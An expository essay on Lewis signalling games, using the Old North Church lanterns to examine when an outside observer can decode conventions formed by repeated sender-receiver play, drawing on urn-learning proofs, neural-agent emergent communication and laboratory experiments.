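# Can an outside observer decode the conventions that form in repeated sender-receiver games?

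## Signalling games and what an observer can see

A signalling game models communication between two players. The sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and then acts. In the simplest version, both players want an act that suits the state, and the signals have no meaning at the start. If the two play often enough, they may settle on a convention, a regular use for each signal. The signals then mean something to the players, but not necessarily to an outside observer. How much the observer can work out depends on the game, the history of the convention, and what the observer sees besides the signals.

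### The lantern game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced these games in *Convention* (1969) with a story from the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston watches the British troops and hangs lanterns in the belfry to tell the rider Paul Revere what they are doing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of experiments on communication, sets the story out as a game with three states (the troops stay home, set out by land, or set out by sea), three signals (no lantern, one, or two) and three acts (Revere goes home, warns the countryside of an attack by land, or warns it of an attack by sea). The states are equally likely, and each player earns 8 if the act fits the state and nothing otherwise. The choice of signal does not directly affect the payoffs, which is what economists mean by cheap talk.

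Historically, Revere was on the sending side. In *A Letter from Col. Paul Revere to the Corresponding Secretary*, he recalled agreeing with a Colonel Conant and some other men in Charlestown, across the river, that two lanterns would mean the British were going out by water and one would mean by land. A friend made the signals, so the men in Charlestown were the receivers. The rest of the example follows the philosophers' version, in which Revere is the receiver.

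A plan for the sexton assigns a signal to each state, and a plan for Revere assigns an act to each signal. Each has 27 possible plans (three options in each of three situations), and neither man's plan works without a matching plan from the other. *Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms* (Staudacher, 2010) gives an example of a mismatch. Revere reads no lantern as "home", one as "land" and two as "sea", while the sexton hangs none for sea, one for home and two for land. When the troops come by sea, the sexton hangs no lantern, so Revere concludes that they are staying home and goes to bed. This pair of plans fails in all three states, although each plan is orderly on its own.

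### Conventions and signalling systems

Lewis's interest was in how a signal can have a meaning by convention when nobody has yet got a language in which to agree on one. His definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes in full, concerns a group of people who face the same kind of situation again and again. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention if

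- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- there is some other regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would likewise have preferred all to follow, had at least all but one followed it.

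All this must also be common knowledge in the group: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on upwards.

The last clause on the list, which makes conventions arbitrary, is the one that causes difficulty for an observer. W. V. Quine, in his foreword to Lewis's book, called the keynote of conventionality "a certain indifference". The common-knowledge condition is more disputed. Staudacher would drop it, citing vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators and presumably use them without deliberating. Without that condition, a convention is a regularity that players follow because the others do, where another regularity would have served as well. This looser definition covers simple learning rules and neural networks as well as people.

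In the lantern game, the conventions that Lewis cared about are signalling systems, in which each state has its own signal and each signal leads to the right act. Both players then earn 8 every night. Blume and colleagues also describe equilibria (pairs of plans that neither player can improve on by changing alone) that transmit less information. Under pooling, the sexton sends the same signal in every state, and Revere can do no better than always take the same act, which is right one night in three. The same holds if the sexton "babbles" by picking lanterns at random. Under partial pooling, he uses one signal for two of the states and another for the third. Revere is then right two nights in three, and the average payoff is about 5.3, compared with 2.7 under pooling.

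How many signalling systems are there? The sexton can give "home" any of three signals, "land" either of the remaining two, and "sea" the one left over. Each of these codes has exactly one plan for Revere that completes it. That makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 signalling systems:

| Redcoats stay home | Set out by land | Set out by sea |
|---|---|---|
| no lantern | one | two |
| no lantern | two | one |
| one | no lantern | two |
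| one | two | no lantern |
| two | no lantern | one |
| two | one | no lantern |

A game with *n* states, *n* signals and *n* acts has *n*! possible signalling systems, where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Two states allow two systems, as *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) illustrates, and ten states allow 3,628,800.

Every row of the table pays 8 in every state, so the payoffs give the players no reason to choose one row over another. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, make the point with a smaller table for Revere and the sexton, in which "one if by land, two if by sea" pays as well as the reverse, as long as both men use the same one. Game theorists' tests for discarding implausible equilibria do not narrow the choice. Some of the tests depend on what the receiver would believe after a signal that the sender never sends. Blume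 and colleagues explain that these don't help with cheap talk, because any outcome of the game can also arise in an equilibrium that uses every signal, which leaves no unsent signal to reason about. Tests that allow for small mistakes by the players don't rule out even an equilibrium in which both players randomise over all their plans and no information passes.

Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* reports Simon Huttegger's result that, in games of this shape, signalling systems are the only equilibria in which a player who switches plans alone is sure to do worse. This stricter requirement rules out the other equilibria, but all six signalling systems meet it, so an observer who assumes the players are good at the game still has six codes to choose from.

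Something outside the payoffs has to determine which code the players adopt. Lewis, following the economist Thomas Schelling, named agreement, salience and precedent. An observer may share the players' sense of what is salient. Leaving the belfry dark on a quiet night saves the sexton a climb, and most people would think of it first. Two of the six codes have that feature. If players nearly always settle on one of those two, the choice is less arbitrary than the payoff table suggests, and an observer who knows this can try them first. Some philosophers now treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree for similar reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, who tie it to how likely a solution is to emerge and persist, and Cailin O'Connor, who measures it by the likelihood of emergence. This seems right, and it matters for decoding because the observer's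 difficulty depends on how evenly the probability is spread over the possible codes, with all *n*! of them equally likely only in the extreme case.

### What repeated play adds

The lanterns of 1775 needed no repetition, because the men had talked beforehand. Players who cannot talk have to build a code from their own history. In each round, as *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) describes it, the sender sees the state and chooses a signal, the receiver sees the signal and acts, and both collect their payoffs. On Lepore and Stone's account, the players do little more than guess in the first round, and sometimes the guess works. A success sets a precedent, which makes the same choice more likely next time, and eventually each player has good reason to expect the other to stick to it. Which code they end up with can depend on accidents in the early rounds, so *Spontaneous emergence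 of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) treats models of change over time as necessary for explaining how one signalling system prevails over equally good alternatives.

Repetition also helps the observer. Someone who watches the lanterns for a season can see how often each signal appears and in what context, which a single lantern on a single night cannot show.

Many codes do not start from nothing. Suppose the sexton wrote notices in English instead of hanging lanterns. On the first night the board might read "the troops are leaving by boat", a week later "boat", and by the end of the month "b". Or the word might stay the same while its use widened, until "boat" stood for any large movement of troops. Both are cases of drift, a change in a code that takes messages away from their original meaning or their original resemblance to their object. A passer-by who knew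 English could read the first notice without having met the sexton, but might not understand the last. Lewis's theory is less helpful here. Malcomson, in *New Solutions, Old Problems*, argues that Lewis explained how speakers could agree on meanings without already having a language, but not how conventions can fix the meaning of an innovative use. A shared starting point helps an observer in a way that invented symbols never do, but drift gradually removes that help.

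### What a British spy could learn

Suppose the sexton and Revere play the lantern game every night for a season and have settled on one of the six signalling systems. A British spy can see the belfry, but he took no part in forming the code and cannot question either man.

An observer who sees only the lanterns is a messages-only observer. He can tell that there are three signals (no lanterns, one or two), which means that the sexton distinguishes at most three states, and he can count how often each signal appears. He cannot tell what the lanterns mean, or whether they mean anything. If the three states are equally likely, and one night's state does not depend on the last, a sexton with a perfect code and a sexton who draws lots to choose the signal will both produce the three signals equally often and in no particular order.

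Next, give the spy the set of possible referents: he hears in a tavern that the lanterns concern the redcoats, and that the sexton reports one of three things. He now has six codes to consider and can at least guess. The lanterns still tell him nothing about the troops. A measure due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which Martínez sets out, makes this exact. The information that a signal carries in favour of a state is

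log₂ Pr(state | signal) − log₂ Pr(state).

For Revere, two lanterns raise the probability of "sea" from 1/3 to 1, so the formula gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. For a spy who thinks all six codes equally likely, the probability of "sea" stays at 1/3 when he sees the lanterns, so the signal carries zero bits for him. To identify the code, he needs log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, which must come from a source other than the lanterns.

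An observer who knows the game and how often each state occurs can work out what the signals mean. The example used equal probabilities for convenience, but a real army stays in barracks most nights. Suppose the spy knows that in a hundred nights it stays home on ninety, marches on eight and takes to the boats on two. If the belfry is dark on about ninety nights, shows two lanterns on about eight and one on about two, he can match signals to states in order of frequency and recover the whole code without ever observing the army. If marches and boat trips are equally common, at five nights each, he can identify the signal for "home" but cannot tell the other two apart. The method also assumes that the sexton gives each state its own signal.

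A spy who can also follow Revere needs far fewer observations. Suppose he sees one lantern and then sees Revere ride off to warn of an attack by land. If he knows that the pair have a signalling system, this observation cuts the six possible codes to two. A second observation, with a different signal, leaves one. In general, observing *n* − 1 different signals is enough, because the last can be worked out by elimination. But the receiver's acts show only how he interprets a signal. In a partially pooling pair of strategies, for example, the sexton hangs one lantern whenever the troops leave, whether by land or by sea, and Revere always responds by warning of an attack by land. The spy would conclude that one lantern means "by land", but on half of those nights the troops would be leaving by sea.

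To catch that mistake he has to see the states. An observer who has both the signals and the states can recover the sender's half of the code directly, whether or not the receiver understands it. (Whether two lanterns then mean "they are coming by sea" or "warn of an attack by sea" is a further question, which a list of states and signals does not settle.)

The British command was in this strong position because the states were the movements of its own army, but it lacked repetition. According to the American Battlefield Trust's *Old North Church*, the two lanterns hung for less than a minute combined. An officer who saw them and knew that his troops were crossing the water could have inferred the signal for "sea", but two possible codes would have remained for the other signals. It would have been easier to ask an informer for the code. Revere wrote that someone was passing the committee's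 secrets to General Gage, the British governor, and that suspicion later fell on Dr Benjamin Church, one of the few men whom the committee trusted. Such a leak bears on how well a code stays secret from people inside the group, whereas decoding concerns what someone can recover from the outside.

### How much counts as decoding

An observer decodes messages if they can recover what the messages stand for more often than chance would allow. The most demanding result is full decoding, in which the observer matches every signal to its state and could act on the signals as well as Revere.

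An observer may instead learn which messages are close in meaning without learning what any of them means. Say the spy cannot follow Revere but can see his stable. The horse is saddled on nights with one or two lanterns, and never when the belfry is dark. The spy may conclude that one lantern and two lanterns have similar meanings and that a dark belfry means something different. He then knows some of the code's structure, though he may wrongly believe the messages are about smuggled tea.

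Guessing above chance is the weakest of these results and the easiest to overrate, because the chance rate depends on how often each state occurs. With three equally likely states, a blind guess is right one time in three, which is also the score Martínez gives for a receiver who ignores the signals. If an army stays home 90 nights in 100, a spy who never looks at the belfry and always says "home" is right 90 per cent of the time. A fair test compares the observer's accuracy with that of the best guess they could have made without the messages.

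A single code is also a small sample, however many nights it covers. A spy who picks one of the six codes at random and uses it all season has a one in six chance of getting every signal right, a one in two chance of getting exactly one right, and a one in three chance of getting none right. He could therefore read the belfry perfectly for a hundred nights by luck. Evidence that outsiders can decode a given kind of code has to come from many independently formed codes, or from observers who can say in advance why they expect one code and not another.

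## Why messages alone can reveal nothing about a code learned from scratch

The British spy learned nothing about the troops from the lanterns because he thought all six codes equally likely. If the sexton and Revere had learned their code by trial and error from a blank start, he would still have no reason to favour one code over another, even if he knew how they had learned it and watched a whole season of lanterns. This can be proved for any players who learn that way, as long as the states are equally common and nothing else distinguishes them. The proof needs a definite account of how the players learn.

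### Learning with urns

The usual account is Roth-Erev reinforcement, named after the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. A player picks each option with a probability proportional to the rewards it has brought so far. Skyrms applied the rule to signalling games, where it is easy to follow if pictured as urns full of balls.

In a two-state version of the lantern game, the troops leave every night, by land or by sea with equal probability, and the sexton hangs one lantern or two. He keeps an urn for each state, and Revere keeps an urn for each signal. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) starts every urn with one ball of each kind. So each of the sexton's urns holds a ball marked "one" and a ball marked "two", and each of Revere's holds a ball marked "land" and a ball marked "sea".

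Each night the sexton draws a ball at random from the urn for that night's state and hangs the number of lanterns marked on it. Revere draws from the urn for the lanterns he sees and gives the warning marked on his ball. Both men put their balls back. If the warning was right, each adds another ball of the kind he drew to the urn it came from. If it was wrong, they change nothing. Five nights might go like this, with the chance of each draw in brackets:

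| Night | Troops go by | Lanterns | Revere warns of | Balls added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sea | two (1/2) | land (1/2) | none |
| 2 | sea | one (1/2) | sea (1/2) | "one" to the sea urn, "sea" to the one-lantern urn |
| 3 | land | two (1/2) | land (1/2) | "two" to the land urn, "land" to the two-lantern urn |
| 4 | sea | one (2/3) | sea (2/3) | "one" to the sea urn, "sea" to the one-lantern urn |
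| 5 | land | one (1/3) | sea (3/4) | none |

The sexton's sea urn now holds three balls marked "one" and one marked "two", and his land urn holds one marked "one" and two marked "two". If the troops go by sea on the sixth night, he hangs one lantern with probability 3/4, and Revere reads it correctly with probability 3/4. They could also succeed by way of two lanterns, with probability 1/4 × 1/3. Together that makes 65 per cent. The same sum for land gives 53 per cent, so their average chance of success has gone from 50 per cent to 59. A code is forming in which one lantern means "sea", the reverse of the historical one, and the only reason is how the draws fell on the second and third nights. (NetLogo's *Signaling Game* is a simulation of the same process that anyone can run, with up to eight states.)

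### How often the urns reach a code

Argiento and colleagues proved that in the two-state game, the share of successful rounds tends to 1 with probability 1. The players always end up with one of two signalling systems, and each is equally likely.

Their proof follows a single number. Take the sexton's balls as shares of all the balls in his two urns, and let

Q = (land, one) × (sea, two) − (land, two) × (sea, one).

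Q is zero when both urns have the same mix of balls, so the lanterns do not depend on the troops. It is 1/4 when the pair has fully settled on "one if by land", and −1/4 for the reverse. After the five nights above, it is (1 × 1 − 2 × 3)/49, or about −0.10. Argiento and colleagues show that the average effect of a round is to push Q further from zero in whichever direction it already lies, and that chance in the draws prevents it from settling at zero. The hardest part of the proof was ruling out that one urn, or one signal, falls behind the rest. The even split between the codes depends on the starting balls, and other starting contents can make one code more likely.

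With more than two states, success is no longer certain. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the urns for a million rounds per run with equally likely states. The players failed to reach a signalling system in 9.6 per cent of runs with three states, 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight. (He describes a failure as a success rate under 0.8, but the eight-state figure seems to be based on a stricter cut-off, because it equals the share of runs outside his top band of success rates.) Longer play made little difference, with 19 of 100 four-state runs still failing after 100 million rounds.

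The failures were cases of partial pooling. In one of the three-state runs that Barrett prints in full, the sender used signal 1 almost every time in both state B and state C, and divided state A between signals 0 and 2 in a ratio of about 56 to 44. The pair had two signals for A and one shared by B and C, and they succeeded two times in three. Argiento and colleagues had seen such outcomes in simulations and left open whether they were permanent or very slow to disappear. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* later proved that they can be permanent. Any pattern of synonyms and shared signals has some chance of becoming permanent, as long as no link between a state and a signal is part of both a synonym and a shared signal.

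Small changes to the rule can prevent most of the failed runs. When Barrett's players also took out a ball after each failed round, the share of successful runs in the four-state game rose from 78.1 to 99.2 per cent. Laboratory experiments are needed to find out how often human players succeed.

### Why the observer cannot tell the codes apart

As in the game above, suppose there are *n* equally likely states, drawn independently each round, and success earns the same reward in every state. Suppose also that the sender's urns all start with the same contents, and that each of the receiver's urns starts with equal numbers of balls for every act.

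A complete history of play lists the state, the signal and the act in every round. We can rewrite this history using any permutation of the states, as long as we permute the acts to match and leave the signals unchanged. For example, if we swap land and sea, we also swap the act that suits land with the act that suits sea. The rewritten history has exactly the same probability as the original.

1. In the first round every state has probability 1/*n*, the sender's urns are all alike, and the receiver's urn holds every act equally often. The swap therefore changes none of the three probabilities that make up the round.
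2. An act matches its state after the swap if and only if it matched before. So the players succeed in the same rounds in both histories.
3. After a success, they add the same balls as in the original history, but with the states and acts swapped. Whatever the land urn holds in one history, the sea urn holds in the other.
4. The second round therefore begins from urns that are copies of the original ones with the labels exchanged, and the argument of the first step applies again, and so on for every later round.

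For any sequence of messages an observer hears, each history that produces those messages and leaves the pair with a given code has an equally probable counterpart that produces the same messages but leaves them with the permuted code. Summing over all histories shows that the two codes are equally likely given the messages. Since permuting the states can turn any signalling system into any other, all *n*! systems remain equally likely, however many messages the observer hears.

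The five-night history in the table, for example, has a probability of 1 in 18,432. Swapping land and sea throughout gives another history with the same probability and the same lanterns every night, but in it the two men are moving toward the opposite code.

Knowing the outcome of each round does not help, because of the second step. Twin histories have their successes and failures in the same places, so a spy who hears each morning whether Revere's warning was right is no closer to knowing what it was about. (Seeing the warning itself would be another matter, since acts tell land from sea.)

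As with the sexton who draws lots, the messages need not show that a code exists, because a perfect code and random signals both give any particular sequence of *t* messages the probability (1/*n*)^*t*. The probabilities differ slightly while the pair is still learning. If the sexton hangs one lantern on the first night, the chance that he hangs one again on the second is 13/24, because he may have added a ball in between. If he tossed a coin instead, it would be 1/2. An observer who compared enough pairs could therefore tell that some learning was taking place.

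An outside observer can also sometimes detect pooling. In Barrett's failed three-state run, signal 1 made up about two-thirds of the messages, which is impossible if three equally common states each have their own signal. An observer could infer that two states shared signal 1. If he also knew the outcomes, he would find that signal 1 failed half the time, while the other two signals almost never failed. He would learn this much about the code's structure, but nothing about which two states share the signal.

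Little of this depends on the urns. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) lists variants in which players remove balls after failures, forget past experience or limit the number of balls in an urn. The proof covers all of these if the learning rule treats every state and its act alike. The same holds for neural networks. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that a training process that produces one best code will produce every relabelled version of it equally often in other runs.

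Players who know the states by name can break the requirement that they treat the states alike, because they can base their code on the names. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models had to signal which lever was correct to a partner without any prior agreement. Gemini 3 Pro relied on alphabetical order, in which apple comes before orange and blue before red. DeepSeek V3.2 signalled "square" if the correct lever was the same as the last one it knew to be correct, and "circle" if it had changed. An observer who knew a model's habit would have a good first guess at the code, but would need to know which model was playing, because the most common strategies of these two models and a third, Grok 4.1 Fast, were mutually incompatible.

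### Counting signals when some states are commoner

The proof assumes from its first step that the states are equally frequent, and it fails without that assumption. Suppose that the troops stay home with probability 0.5, march with probability 0.3 and go by boat with probability 0.2. The spy knows these probabilities and that each state has its own signal, so he can again match signals to states in order of frequency. How many messages does he need?

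He can compare two codes by asking how probable each makes the messages he has seen. Take the two codes that agree on the signal for "home" but exchange the signals for "land" and "sea". A "home" signal is equally probable under both and does not help to choose between them. Each appearance of the true "land" signal multiplies the odds in favour of the right code by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and each appearance of the true "sea" signal divides them by 1.5. Since the first happens on 30 per cent of nights and the second on 20 per cent, the average gain in the logarithm of the odds is

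0.3 × ln 1.5 − 0.2 × ln 1.5 = 0.1 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.041 nats per message.

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The average gain is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the quantity *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* uses to measure the information in a signal. For odds of 100 to 1 the spy needs ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, which would take about 114 messages on average if the odds could move smoothly. But each step changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so the true "land" signal has to get 12 appearances ahead, which takes 120 messages on average at a net gain of one every ten nights.

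For any two states with frequencies *p* and *q*, the gain per message is (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*). Distinguishing "home" from "land" takes about 45 messages on average, and "home" from "sea" about 17. The time needed to decode the whole code therefore depends mostly on the two states closest in frequency. Distinguishing two states with frequencies of 0.26 and 0.24 would take nearly 2,900 messages, or almost eight years at one lantern message a night, and the sexton might well change his code in that time.

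### What unequal frequencies do to the code

Unequal state frequencies help the observer but make it harder for the players to form a good code. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, explains why using a population in which strategies spread when they earn more. Suppose one of two states occurs 90 per cent of the time, half the senders always send signal 1, and the other half always send signal 2. Receivers who ignore the signals and always choose the act for the common state are right 90 per cent of the time. A newcomer who acts on the signals, hoping to meet a sender who uses them properly, is right only half the time with the existing senders. When the two states are equally common, ignoring the signals also succeeds only half the time, so the newcomer loses nothing by acting on them.

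Urn learners face a similar problem. Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, points out that a sender with urns consults only the one for the current state. If a signal already serves a common state, nothing in the rare state's urn discourages the sender from using it there too, and since the rare state seldom comes up, the pair loses little by the confusion. Barrett ran 100 three-state games at each of several sets of frequencies and found a steep decline:

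| Frequencies of the three states | Runs that reached a signalling system |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% |

In the last row, 37 of the runs ended with a success rate of 0.8, which a receiver can achieve without looking at the signals.

This is a serious problem for decoding by frequency, which assumes that every state has its own signal. In an example with the same frequencies as before (0.5 for home, 0.3 for land and 0.2 for sea), the sexton hangs one lantern whenever the troops leave, by land or by sea. When they stay home, he leaves the belfry dark on 60 per cent of nights and hangs two lanterns on the rest. Revere warns of an attack by land when he sees one lantern and otherwise goes to bed. He is right 80 per cent of the time, and neither man can do better by changing his own plan alone.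 The spy sees one lantern on 50 per cent of nights, a dark belfry on 30 per cent and two lanterns on 20 per cent. He would expect exactly these frequencies from a perfect code, so he concludes that one lantern means "home", darkness means "land" and two lanterns mean "sea". He is wrong every night, and becomes more confident with every message. Learning the outcomes would help him here, because one lantern leads to a wrong warning two times in five, which never happens in a perfect code.

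The observer's interest conflicts with the players', but some state probabilities serve both. Skyrms reports a calculation by Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger for two-state populations in which a few individuals in each generation take up strategies at random. If these random changes are equally rare among senders and receivers, signalling evolves from almost any starting point as long as the probability of the more common state is below a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. At a probability of 0.75, which is below that threshold, an observer reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about ten messages.

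A different learning rule can remove the conflict. In Shearer's version, the sender goes through the signals in a fixed order and decides whether to use each one, with a probability that depends on how often it has worked for the current state and how often for others. The sender is therefore unlikely to use a signal for a rare state if it mostly stands for a common one. Shearer proves that players who follow this rule reach a signalling system with probability one, for any number of states and any frequencies. An observer who waits long enough can therefore trust the frequency method. The fixed order also gives the observer a clue before any counting, because the players no longer treat all signals alike. In simulations with five states, the first signal in the order went to the most common state in 47.5 per cent of runs, compared with the 20 per cent expected from a blind guess.

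### Signals that cost energy

Counting takes time, and an observer may want to interpret the first message he sees. Differences in the effort of sending each signal can help him do this, but only if the states are also unequally common. Suppose the sexton wants to hang as few lanterns as possible. If the three states are equally common, every signalling system uses an average of one lantern a night, so he has no reason to prefer any of them. The relabelling proof covers this case too, because the effort of sending a signal doesn't depend on the state. With frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the code that uses the fewest lanterns is darkness for "home", one lantern for "land" and two for "sea", which averages 0.7 lanterns a night. The reverse averages 1.3. If the spy knows the frequencies and believes that the sexton has found the code with the lowest average, he can tell on the first night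 that one lantern means "land".

Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, tested this idea with simulated robot arms. The sender receives one of a list of intents, such as "yes", "no" or "come here", and moves a four-jointed arm for five time steps. The receiver sees a noisy version of the movement and guesses the intent. Both are neural networks, and each pair trains separately. The training rewards correct guesses and penalises movements for the energy they use. Intents follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The best solution is to give the most common intent the movement that uses the least energy, the second most common the movement that uses the next least, and so on. Separately trained pairs should therefore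 arrive at similar codes.

Bullard and colleagues tested this by adding a third-party observer, a new network with random initial weights. They fixed the codes of ten trained senders, trained the observer on the movements of eight of them with the true intents as the answers, and tested it on the other two. The observer saw only messages from the two test senders, but it had already been taught the meanings of messages in eight codes formed under the same conditions. In some versions it received the full movement, and in others only the amount of energy the movement used. The table gives its accuracy with senders whose own partners had seen full movements during training, alongside the score for always guessing the most common intent.

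| Number of intents | Always guessing the commonest | Observer with full movements | Observer with energy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

With energy alone, the observer could decode strangers' movements well above the level of the best blind guess, though far from fully when there were more than two intents. Two test senders are a small sample of codes, but the relabelling argument says that without frequencies and costs there should have been nothing to find. (The introduction to the paper credits the 0.61 to a round of pretraining. In the results it belongs to the version without pretraining, and the version with it scored 0.56.)

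When given the full movements, the observer did worse than blind guessing with both five and ten intents. It could have computed the energy from them, but it did not learn from eight examples of other codes that energy was the relevant feature and the particular gestures were incidental. The successful observer did not have to learn this, because the researchers had given it only the energy. Pretraining the senders to use little energy for every intent before they learned to communicate raised the full-movement score for ten intents from 0.30 to 0.56. It helped much less with five intents, where the score only reached 0.44, the same as blind guessing.

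The codes themselves were imperfect. With five intents, the frequencies were about 0.44, 0.22, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.09. During training, the most common intent nearly always kept the movement that took the least effort, but the fourth and fifth kept swapping movements, and the rarer one often ended up with the easier movement. The lantern example suggests that this happens because a sender saves less effort by ordering two intents correctly when their frequencies are closer. Swapping the signals for "land" and "sea" in the code that uses the fewest lanterns adds an average of only a tenth of a lantern a night. An observer who counts signals also has trouble telling apart states with similar frequencies.

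Signals that take equal energy cause a further difficulty. In a simpler game without bodies, Bullard and colleagues paired senders with receivers from other pairs. There were five intents and ten possible actions, each requiring a different amount of energy. When some intents were more frequent than others but using energy carried no penalty, these strangers understood each other 15 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for partners who had trained together. Adding the penalty raised the strangers' figure to 58 per cent, with large variation between pairs. But when the game had 17 actions, and all except the one that took the least energy matched three others in energy use, strangers managed only 35 per cent, less than the 44 per cent they would have got by always guessing the most common intent. When a pair uses two actions that take the same energy for two different intents, the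 choice of which action goes with which intent is as arbitrary as in the original lantern game.

Later work has mostly tried to change the players. In the 2021 follow-up, Bullard and colleagues compare the codes of separately trained pairs, look for relabellings that turn one code into another, and train new pairs not to rely on distinctions that those relabellings would scramble. In a small game where a robot signals by the square it moves to, this produced codes that agents could use with partners they had not trained with, even when some moves carried the same penalty. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the approach to relabellings that the agents learn for themselves, without advance information about the game. A sender trained in this way is also easier for an outside observer to decode, because it has given up the arbitrary part of its code, but it can express only what the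 remaining differences in penalty and frequency allow. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that when several possible referents are still symmetric, removing arbitrary conventions does not determine which one the agents should coordinate on. It gives them shared attention as an additional clue, and an observer would need access to that clue to follow them.

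## Laboratory players given meaningless symbols

The relabelling argument holds for learners who have no reason to prefer one code to another. People usually have such reasons, because they know the alphabet, the order of the numbers and the layout of a keyboard, and they expect other people to know them too. Researchers who wanted to see whether people can build a code from nothing had to remove these clues, so they nearly recreated the conditions in which an outsider cannot learn anything from the messages alone.

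### Six senders and six receivers

Andreas Blume, Douglas DeJong, Yong-Gwan Kim and Geoffrey Sprinkle reported their experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games* (1998). Crawford wrote in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (1998) that he knew of no other experiments on signalling without a common language, except a follow-up by some of the same researchers.

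Each group had six senders and six receivers, who kept their roles throughout and played with a randomly chosen partner in every round. The game had two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. The right act gave each player 700 points, worth a 70 per cent chance of winning a dollar, and the wrong act gave them nothing. After each round, the players learned what had happened in their own pair. They also saw the states and signals of all six senders in every round so far, but not the other receivers' acts.

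Fifteen groups began with 20 rounds in which the signals were the letters A and B. In their survey, Blume and colleagues give the share of pairs that achieved the outcome a signalling system would produce:

| Round | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful pairs | 48% | 65% | 74% | 88% | 95% |

In the last round, 11 of the 15 groups had a perfect score, but they could have reached it much sooner. Senders could see the record, so they could have marked state 1 with whichever signal had most often stood for it so far, and state 2 with the other signal. If everyone had followed that rule, they would have agreed on a code as soon as the record favoured one signal, probably within a round or two.

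### Taking the clues away

A pairing of signal and state is salient if it stands out to everyone, so that each player can expect the others to notice it. When the signals are letters, an obvious pairing is A for the first state and B for the second. Blume's group set the payoffs to create a competing clue by making act 2 the correct response to state 1 and act 1 the correct response to state 2. A player who takes A as a name for the first state therefore uses the opposite code from a player who takes it as a recommendation of the first act.

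The letters may have given some clue to their meaning even though the first-round score was 48 per cent, about what blind guessing would produce. Suppose that 60 per cent of senders used A for state 1, because they could see the state, while only 40 per cent of receivers read it that way, because they were choosing between acts. They would then agree in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of pairs. An outsider who guessed that A meant state 1 would be right 60 per cent of the time, more often than the senders' own partners.

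*Learning in Sender-Receiver Games* (Blume, DeJong and colleagues, 1998) describes how later sessions prevented players from relying on natural associations between symbols and states. All the players had the same two abstract symbols, but the computer gave each player a private translation between those symbols and two hidden labels. One player's circle might therefore appear as a cross on a partner's screen. The order of the symbols on the screen also varied between players. Each translation stayed fixed, so players could learn what a symbol meant on their own screen. But nobody could gain by assuming that a circle goes naturally with state 1, because a partner who reasoned the same way might be looking at a cross.

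Three groups played the basic game in this form. They communicated no better than chance at first, but in round 20 every pair succeeded. In one group, senders in both states split evenly between the two signals in the first round, and by round 7 all of them were using the same code. Behaviour typically settled within five to seven rounds, faster than in the sessions with letters, but these players had already practised for 20 rounds with A and B. Crawford reports that communication emerged more slowly in the scrambled treatments than in similar ones where players had a common language.

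The trend towards a signalling system was much weaker by round 20 in groups without the shared record, where players saw only the results of their own pairs.

Blume and colleagues also fitted two models of learning to the senders' choices. In one, players repeat choices that have paid off for them, much as in the urn model, except that older results count for less. In the other, they choose by the average payoff that each signal has brought to all senders. Each model explained about four-fifths of the variation in messages. Blume and DeJong, in *Learning and communication in sender-receiver games*, later found that the data favoured the first model when players had no shared record.

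### When senders would rather not be understood

In three other versions, the receiver had a third act that paid both players 400 in either state. In one of these, the right act still paid both players 700, and the safe option did not weaken the tendency towards a signalling system. In the other two, the right act paid the sender only 200 and the receiver either 700 or 500, so the sender would prefer the receiver to learn nothing and choose the safe option.

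A signalling system is still an equilibrium in these versions. Once receivers act on both signals, a sender who uses the wrong one gets nothing instead of 200, and there is no third signal that would make the receiver play safe. But the players may never reach that equilibrium. A receiver who can earn 700 does better by acting on a signal than by playing safe if the signal indicates one state with a probability above 4/7 (about 57 per cent). A receiver who can earn only 500 needs a probability above 80 per cent, and few signals are that reliable while a code is still forming.

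The results followed this pattern. Some groups still reached a signalling system even though the senders would have been better off without one. Pooling prevailed when the system was also hard to reach. Blume, DeJong and colleagues then tested four sets of incentives in *Evolution of communication with partial common interest* and found that theories of equilibrium selection gave useful but imperfect predictions of how often each outcome would occur. When players' interests conflict, an outside observer also has to consider that there may be no code to decode.
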